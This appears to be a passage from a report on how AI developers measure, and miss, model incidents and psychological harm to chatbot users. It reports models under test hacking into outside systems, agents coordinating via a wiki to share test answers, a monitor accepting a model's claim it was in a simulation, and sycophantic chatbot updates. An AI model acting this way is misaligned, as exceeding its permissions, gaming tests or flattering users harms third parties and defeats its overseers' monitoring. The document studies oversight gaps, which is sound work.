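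Developer A fails ten times as often as B but reports less than a third as many incidents. A never detects most of its failures, so a legal deadline for reporting can't help with them. If A detected 900 failures instead of 100 and nothing else changed, it would report 90 incidents instead of 10 and look nine times worse without being any less safe. Mark Zuckerberg complained of a similar effect in 2021, when discussing Meta's reports of child abuse material.

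Researchers in medicine have measured these losses. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often doctors and others reported drug side effects, and the median study found that 94% went unreported. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared patients' records with hospitals' own incident reports and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Most of the rest were lost at the classification step, because staff hadn't thought of them as something to report.

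Even aviation, which has a strong reporting culture, misses events. In 2007 the Associated Press revealed that NASA had withheld a survey of about 24,000 pilots, who had reportedly described at least twice as many bird strikes and near collisions as other government monitoring showed. NASA questioned the survey's methods. These figures don't transfer directly to chatbots, but they make it unwise to assume that an incident count is nearly complete.

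### Capture-recapture

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check what share has tags. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases.

Suppose one database holds 60 incidents, another holds 50, and 15 are in both. Someone who merged them would see 95 distinct incidents. The second database caught 15 of the first one's 60, or a quarter. If it also caught a quarter of all incidents, its 50 entries are a quarter of the total:

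N = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

By this estimate, 105 incidents are in neither database. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone means that the true total could reasonably be anywhere from about 130 to 260. The assumptions are:

- Both databases cover the same kind of incident over the same period.
- Whoever compares them can tell when two entries describe the same incident.
- An incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second.
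- In at least one database, every incident had the same chance of getting in.

Public databases of AI failures are likely to break the last two. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on news reports, so both will probably include a chatbot failure that makes headlines and miss one that no journalist hears about. Suppose 200 incidents reached the news and another 1,800 didn't. If each database recorded a random selection of the 200, they could easily produce the figures of 60, 50 and 15. The estimate would be 200 when the true total was 2,000, because it covers only incidents that had some chance of being in the news.

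Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If the person comparing the databases recognised only 10 of the 15 shared incidents, the formula would give 300. Such errors are easy to make. The OECD's monitor has two entries, both summarised by an AI model, for what appears to be one event in August 2026, when Meta disclosed that a model under test had entered another company's system. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the system, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred.

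Statisticians can partly correct for dependence between lists by comparing three or more of them, but no correction can account for incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list. A better approach is to find a second source that doesn't depend on the news, such as a survey of doctors or, if the developer cooperates, a random sample of conversations.

### What a developer can measure in its own logs

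A developer can estimate how many failures its monitor misses by having people read conversations that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm that 800 contain dangerous medical advice. The reviewers then read 10,000 of the other 999,000, chosen at random, and find five more cases. That suggests the monitor missed about 500 of 1,300 cases, or 38%. Because this estimate relies on only five cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 59%, but even a rough estimate is far more informative than the count of 800 alone.

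Reading conversations at random works badly for very rare failures. A developer can instead plant known failures among ordinary conversations and count how many the monitor catches. This takes less work, but it will overstate the share of real failures the monitor catches if the planted ones are more obvious. The developer could also run two different monitors and use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of failures from the overlap in what they catch. That estimate would be too low if the monitors overlook the same failures, which may happen when both are built on the same AI model.

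### OpenAI's search for problems nobody had defined

All these checks require someone to decide in advance what counts as a failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looked for problems that nobody had defined. It had AI models read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those where the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted evidence from the conversation, and grouped the problems to reveal patterns.

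The models reviewed millions of conversations in several languages. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another, a user made an ambiguous request, and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted all of the user's data. ChatGPT also promised users work it couldn't do, and one user waited for hours. As a check, Sheahan compared the results for different versions of ChatGPT. The search picked up differences that users had complained about, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o, although nobody had told the models to look for them.

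Violations of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave were about twice as likely in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Mood is therefore a useful clue, but searching only those conversations could still miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would cover 10 of the 105 violations.

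A search based on mood is least suited to finding harms that people enjoy, because a user who is pleased with bad advice may never show distress. One message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam, was found only because its author sounded upset. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The search also covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and they may differ from those who opted out.

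OpenAI tested the AI judges on conversations that human experts had labeled. Newer models found more real problems with fewer false alarms. But problem cases were more common in these conversations than in ordinary use, and the scores don't show what share of all failures the whole search misses. Sheahan also suggests that even o1, a leading model about a year earlier, wasn't good enough for this work. A developer could therefore fairly say that it couldn't have done such a search in 2023, but companies with models as good as OpenAI's can no longer fairly say they can't do one.

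### When models under test reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning during many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not during these tests.

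In late May an OpenAI team saw models using the internet when they weren't supposed to, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp how serious the behaviour was. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says that responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI detected the problem both times but underestimated it when classifying it. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while OpenAI's blog post of the same day says "should have". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, calls the report's wording careful.

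Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its models only on 20 July, after investigating another alert, and disclosed the connection publicly a day later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

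OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but for its investigation OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Their success on an incident the company has studied for weeks is weak evidence of how often they would miss a different one. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

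Anthropic had similar incidents but no record of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its old transcripts on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had noticed that the models had internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. On 20 July, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident. Routine spot checks probably wouldn't have found them, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

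In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that the first search had left out. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The second search is good evidence that Anthropic didn't overlook dozens of similar incidents. It is weaker evidence that there was no fifth incident, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four known ones. Anthropic also reports that when it ran some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, they failed to flag the incident that worried it most. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted that reasoning.

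The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta, which disclosed the incident in August, blamed a configuration error by Irregular, which had also built the tests in Anthropic's cases. Developers that share a testing partner may miss the same failures, so a clean record at one does less to confirm a clean record at another.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

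On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about monitoring months before the break-in. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of the report. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

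OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report.

The emails are evidence that somebody asked for better monitoring, and OpenAI's use of similar monitors elsewhere suggests this was feasible. Executives reportedly gave speed as their reason. Nothing in the reported exchange suggests they feared what monitoring would find.

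### What outsiders could find

In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing the incidents but argues that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them. That claim fits Anthropic's cases well, since even the victims it reached hadn't noticed. It is too strong for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own, although it couldn't tell whose models were responsible.

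In early September, outside researchers reported that thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to swap answers to a test. A Reuters report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. If so, the company had a record of the incident but had not disclosed it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it is unconfirmed and most of the new sites haven't been linked to any company.

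One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the original researchers' data to an AI agent and told it to look for similar names and phrases. This is a sensible way to find more sites, but it would make a capture-recapture estimate unreliable, because he was most likely to find activity like what the researchers had already seen.

According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, OpenAI replied that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Later in September, it disclosed that its agents had used public information on several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had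 made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department site.

These discoveries all depended on traces left on public websites. Outsiders need access to a company's records to find failures that stay inside it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms when METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face incident. Their review covered roughly one week and left out a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued afterward.

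Outside evaluators can find more incidents when developers give them wider access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR now wants developers to log such incidents systematically.

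### Questions for a firm that reports few incidents

- What share of use does the firm monitor? It should answer separately for public products, business customers, internal use and tests, because OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding but not the tests that led to the break-in.
- What do the monitors look for? A monitor built to catch hacking won't notice bad medical advice.
- What share of failures do the monitors miss, and how did the firm measure it? The best answer involves people reading a random sample of what the monitors passed.
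- How many alerts did staff dismiss, and has anyone else checked a sample of those decisions?
- When the firm learns of a new kind of failure, does it search its old records for earlier cases, and how far back do they go?

The answers to the first and third questions allow a rough estimate. If a firm monitors 30% of use and misses half of the failures there, it detects about 15% of all failures, assuming that the unmonitored use is no more dangerous than the rest. If it found three incidents, the estimated total is three divided by 0.15, or 20. With so few incidents, the true number could easily be anywhere from 4 to nearly 60. If the firm can't supply either percentage, nobody can estimate the total from its three incidents.

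## Checking whether chatbot developers measure psychological harm

For a firm that reports few failures, the missing number is usually the share that its monitors overlook. With psychological harm there is an earlier difficulty, because a developer can measure several things that sound like harm and aren't. When a company says that it tracks its chatbot's effect on mental health, it may mean any of the following:

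- *Response tests.* Testers send the model messages from an invented person in distress and grade its replies.
- *Prevalence counts.* The company searches real conversations and counts the users who show signs of distress.
- *Outcome studies.* Researchers follow people over time and compare those who used the chatbot, or one version of it, with similar people who didn't.

Only outcome studies measure whether a chatbot harms its users. Suppose a chatbot replies well to 99% of suicidal messages, and 0.2% of its users send such a message in a given week. Both figures could be the same whether the chatbot had made those users suicidal or had comforted people who had been suicidal for years. Measuring the quality of replies and the rate of distress is still useful. A reply that encourages a suicidal person is a fault whatever its effect, and a jump in distress after an update is a warning that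 the update may be causing harm.

### OpenAI's study with MIT

OpenAI has run at least one outcome study. The study was prompted by a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, which the company demonstrated in May 2024. Outside testers who tried the voice early told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Its safety researchers therefore worked on the study with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

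That autumn they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then asked participants about loneliness, time spent with other people and dependence on the chatbot. Separately, they used software to search more than three million ordinary conversations for emotional content.

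Voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is the study's best-known finding, but participants largely chose how long to chat rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so heavy use may have made people lonelier or lonely people may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it also can't show whether they ended up better or worse off than they would have without it.

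The trial was also fairly small. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. It would probably miss an effect half that size, which could still matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The criticism had some merit for the findings on heavy use. But the safety researchers' suggestion based on the study was modest: nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. OpenAI could have answered the objection by showing the reminder to a random half of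 its heavy users and, a month later, asking both halves how they were.

Meta gave a similar reason for stopping Project Mercury after its pilot. But OpenAI and MIT published their troubling result in March 2025, before any family had sued OpenAI over a suicide.

### The update of April 2025

A month later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered and agreed with users whether or not they deserved it. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

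OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a missing test in unusual detail. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers about suicide and health. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff were already researching emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work hadn't become part of the release process.

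OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one. The new version did well, so the company overruled its testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The test recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so it measured only whether people liked the new version, even though the change posed a psychological risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users were also more likely to come back to this version every day. A flattering chatbot will tend to do well on all of these measures.

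OpenAI was still developing its own test for sycophancy, but such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The rollback didn't fully solve the problem, because it returned users to the version from late March, and Sam Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

OpenAI's explanation is that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this hadn't been a primary focus. Such use probably did grow, but the danger wasn't new to the company. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. At the time, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's models, and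 some of its users said they depended on their artificial friends to manage depression.

### What OpenAI was not looking for

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that early in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters found almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went to hospital.

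OpenAI still had software that could detect distress. The MIT study had already used some. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes separate software that blocks replies that break its safety rules. The parents of Adam Raine also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If that is right, some of the evidence existed, but nobody added it up or acted on it.

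User complaints were another source of data. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, became convinced over a very long conversation that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the replies were largely generic and that some gave advice on personalisation settings. Nobody escalated the case to the team responsible for safety. If a company classifies such complaints as questions about settings, it will later find few complaints about delusions in its records.

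OpenAI and MIT had made the software from the MIT study public, and Adler then ran it on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The software marked more than 85% of them as showing unwavering agreement. One man's conversation can't show how common such cases are, but the result shows that a tool OpenAI had helped build could detect at least one serious case.

### Counting users in distress

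OpenAI published its first prevalence figures in October 2025, based on a sample of conversations from after the release of GPT-5 that August. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The percentages are shares of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million. That makes 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* gives a total of roughly three million, which is the sum of the three groups if no one belongs to more than one. If many users belonged to more than one group, the true total could be closer to 1.2 million. A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a year,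 since some recover and others fall ill.

OpenAI published the share of messages as well as the share of users, which was good practice. Suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages, a third of the share of users.

OpenAI warned that the estimates "may significantly change as we learn more", as the Pulitzer Center reports. With anything this rare, the count depends heavily on how often the software raises a false alarm. Suppose the software catches 80% of users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, and flags 0.07% of all users. The true share would then be:

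| Users wrongly flagged | True share | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.025% | 200,000 |

Both error rates would be excellent by most standards, but one implies three times as many ill people as the other. The software can also undercount ill people, because it analyzes only what they type. OpenAI later used AI judges to look for problems it had not defined, and they detected some from subtle shifts in tone that a count of explicit signs would miss.

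Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since 5 to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. That may be true, but the two figures don't conflict, because the 5 to 15% covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI's figure covers people who showed signs during a single week.

Staff also read some conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up. More readers might reach more users in time to help, but they wouldn't by themselves produce a better estimate of how common distress is, which requires a random sample.

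### Better replies

Most of what OpenAI has published since then is tests of how its models respond. Scores have improved, but they depend heavily on the test. In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In October it reported a harder test of more than 1,000 conversations about psychosis and mania, on which an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard for a good reply is itself uncertain.

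OpenAI admitted in August that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give a dangerous answer many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can consult in later conversations. With the new training, safe replies in long test conversations rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

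OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% rise in safe replies could mean going from 40% to 60%, which leaves two in five unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten. The conversations were also simulations of dangerous situations, so the results measure the model's behavior but not its effect on users. When OpenAI checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse, it again looked at which replies users preferred.

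Outside groups also test chatbots' responses. In October 2025, the child safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but not at noticing harmful patterns over many exchanges. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the group tested ChatGPT for Teens a year later and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas.

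Developers could use the same approach to measure safeguards that reach beyond the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes software and trained reviewers who may alert parents to signs of serious self-harm, but it doesn't describe any check on how often the alerts work or what happens to the teenagers afterwards. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers both a finding that the alerts had failed and OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. A company can test the alerts without involving a teenager in distress by staging conversations from linked accounts and timing how long an alert takes to reach the parent.

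### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published two large prevalence counts. In June 2025 it used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without staff reading them individually. It classed 2.9% as emotional, meaning that people wanted coaching, counselling, company or advice on relationships. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end of the emotional conversations. Anthropic cautioned that this doesn't show a lasting benefit. Someone may cheer up during a chat every evening and still become more isolated over a year.

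The other count, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), comes closer to measuring harm. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be undermining users' independent judgement, for example by confirming a false belief or by writing messages that people sent to a partner word for word. A severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would have more than 7,000 such conversations daily. In most cases the researchers could identify only the potential for harm, because they could not see what happened after the conversation ended.

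They also found that users rated these conversations more favourably than others. This supports the worry about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, since a developer that relies on ratings may be rewarding the replies it should be trying to detect.

Anthropic also runs response tests. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The company doesn't appear to have published an outcome study of Claude's users.

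### Other developers

Google, Meta and xAI have published much less on this subject. Google's model cards report how often Gemini breaks its content rules, but they don't give separate results for self-harm, one of many subjects the rules cover. Meta has released Llama Guard, a filter for AI conversations with a category for suicide and self-harm, and has reported how accurate it is. xAI, which offers a flirtatious animated companion, tested its Grok 4 model for sycophancy. These are all forms of response testing, and none of the three companies appears to have published a count of users in distress.

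Replika has been a popular companion chatbot for years, but most of the research on it comes from universities. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published a survey of 1,006 students who used it. Thirty of them, or 3%, said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Such reports should be taken seriously, and an outcome study should look for benefits as carefully as for harm. But the survey had no comparison group, and it missed people who had felt worse and stopped using the app.

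The most detailed allegations concern Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the complaint's examples, which the state dates to 2025. In one, a user emailed the help centre to report that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had at least one such report on record, but the email doesn't show how many others there were or whether anyone counted them. It is unclear how the conversations in the other examples came about, and Character.AI says it puts its users' safety first.

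The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI tracked use by platform and age group, including children who gave their age as under 13, and kept the content of chats and data on how people used the app. If so, the company had much of the data it needed to check whether its heaviest young users were struggling. The complaint calls the product an "uncontrolled experiment", but the state has yet to prove its allegations.

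Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. This is weak evidence about how the chatbots behaved in 2025, because Character.AI had since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools. A few attempts also cover very little of a service that reportedly had more than 100 million characters.

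In a 2025 study, Yutong Zhang and other outside researchers surveyed 1,131 of its users, 244 of whom donated their chats. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used them heavily. As with the MIT study, the results can't show whether chatbot use lowered people's wellbeing or low wellbeing led them to use the chatbots this way.

### What each developer measures

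In this table, "nothing found" means only that a public result hasn't turned up.

| Developer | What it measures | On whom or what | How often | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Replies to people in distress | Test conversations | With several updates since August 2025 | Yes, some without starting points |
| OpenAI | Signs of psychosis, suicidal planning and attachment | A sample of ChatGPT users | One set of estimates, October 2025 | Yes |
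| OpenAI | Loneliness, social life and dependence | 981 volunteers | Once, for a month | Yes |
| Anthropic | Replies about suicide and self-harm | Test conversations | December 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Emotional use; threats to independent judgement | 4.5 million and 1.5 million conversations | Once each | Yes |
| Google | Breaches of content rules | Test requests | With new models | Yes, but not separately for self-harm |
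| Meta | Accuracy of a self-harm filter | Labelled examples | With versions of the filter | Yes |
| xAI | Sycophancy | Test questions | With Grok 4 | Yes |
| Character.AI | Use by age group (alleged) | American users | Not stated | No |
| Replika | Nothing found | | | |

Developers measure how their models reply to people in distress, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish the most, have clearly got better at it. Both have also counted signs of trouble in real conversations, which shows that it can be done, but neither appears to publish the figures regularly enough for outsiders to see a trend. The public record contains only one trial that a developer helped to run on whether chatbots make people better or worse. It lasted a month and didn't settle the question. A developer that says it has "no evidence" of psychological harm may be telling the truth, but without an outcome study, that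 is very weak evidence that its chatbot is harmless.

Companies measure use far more regularly than psychological harm. In early 2023, OpenAI began paying a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT announced a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. No comparable target for users' wellbeing is publicly known.

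### The FTC's questions

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, before and after release. The FTC also asked, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement.

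Companies must answer the FTC's orders, whereas they can ignore a researcher's letter, and the FTC can issue the orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The answers should show whether Meta or xAI, for example, has private studies that would fill a blank in the table. Neither Replika's maker nor Anthropic received an order.

The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings from the answers, which isn't unusual. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A similar delay here would put the report in mid-2029, long after the chatbots it describes will have been replaced. Reporting requirements for companion chatbots could make some figures public sooner.

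### Why harm is hard to measure

Developers have better excuses for not measuring psychological harm than for most missing tests. One is that mental illness is common with or without chatbots. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If such planning lasts five or six weeks on average, about 0.15% of adults would be doing it in any given week, which happens to match OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's users. The length of planning is a guess, and ChatGPT's users aren't a cross-section of American adults. The comparison shows only that OpenAI's figure is neither obviously high nor obviously low, and a company can't learn from it whether the chatbot had any effect on users.

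Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and chat all night, so the long conversation could be a symptom. The chatbot could also make that person worse by agreeing with everything they say. Both can happen at once, and even a perfect record of the conversation won't separate them.

Privacy is a serious objection to reading such conversations, though developers don't apply it consistently. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information. A company that permits this can't easily cite privacy as a reason never to count cases of distress. Users might reasonably object to both practices, but a study of volunteers would avoid the problem.

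Character.AI's bankruptcy could give a buyer access to private conversations about users' mental health. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the company or its assets, which include these conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could also reverse the company's restrictions on minors. The conversations might help researchers find out how the chatbots affected children. Deleting them all would protect users but destroy this evidence, so the court might do better to let approved researchers measure those effects first.

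It would be unethical to run an experiment that assigns suicidal people to a chatbot the researchers expect to be worse. But a company that changes its chatbot for everyone also takes a risk with vulnerable users, and it learns less than it would from an experiment. Users in the April 2025 test received an untried chatbot personality, and nobody asked them how they felt afterwards.

### A study that a developer could run

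A developer could get much better evidence by changing one feature at random and following people's wellbeing. The reminder to take a break is a good candidate, because neither version is known to be dangerous. The study might go like this:

1. Invite adults who chat for more than an hour a day, explain the study and ask for consent.
2. Measure depression, loneliness and time spent with other people, using standard questionnaires.
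3. Let a computer decide who gets the reminders.
4. Repeat the questionnaires after one, three and six months, including with people who have stopped using the chatbot.
5. Compare everyone who was offered reminders with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took any breaks.
6. Have clinicians contact participants who report suicidal thoughts, and let an independent board stop the study if one group does clearly worse.

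Comparing the groups as assigned solves the MIT study's problem with heavy use, since lonely people would be equally likely to be assigned to either group. The developer should publish its plan beforehand and let outsiders analyse the results, so that it can't drop an awkward question later.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group still taking part at the end. For a difference of 0.05, it would need about 6,300. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit groups this large more easily than a university could.

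Detecting rare harms takes more users. If 7 users in 10,000 normally show signs of psychosis or mania and a new version doubled that rate, detecting the change would take about 34,000 users in each group. Questionnaires would be impractical on that scale, but a developer could add an automated count of users who show signs of distress to the A/B tests it already runs. Errors in the software would matter less when comparing the groups than when estimating a single rate, because they would affect both groups in much the same way. However, a warmer chatbot might lead people to reveal more distress without causing any, so the developer would still need to question a sample of users directly.

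Such a study would measure the effect of a feature, not of chatbots as a whole. To measure the overall effect, researchers could pay volunteers to give up a chatbot for a month, but they would run into the same problem with expectations as Meta's pilot. Features are also the easiest thing for companies to change. In late 2025 OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults, and said it would ask a new council of outside experts how these might affect wellbeing. Experts can suggest what to look for, but they can't know the effects until somebody measures them.

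Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) have already run randomised trials of this kind, with 3,532 people, varying how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its users. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health. The researchers adjusted the models themselves, so they didn't need a developer's permission, but their trials can't show how ChatGPT or Replika affects people who chose it and have used it for a year.

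Researchers can also run trials with people who are already ill. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. A computer assigned some to use it for four weeks and the rest to a waiting list, while staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, considerably more than in those on the waiting list. Participants' expectations may explain part of the improvement, and a supervised therapy program is very different from a companion chatbot designed to keep people talking.

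No developer appears to have published a trial that changed a feature of its live chatbot for randomly chosen users and then tracked users' wellbeing for months. OpenAI has come closest, and it already has the volunteers and software for such a trial and routinely tests new versions on some users first.

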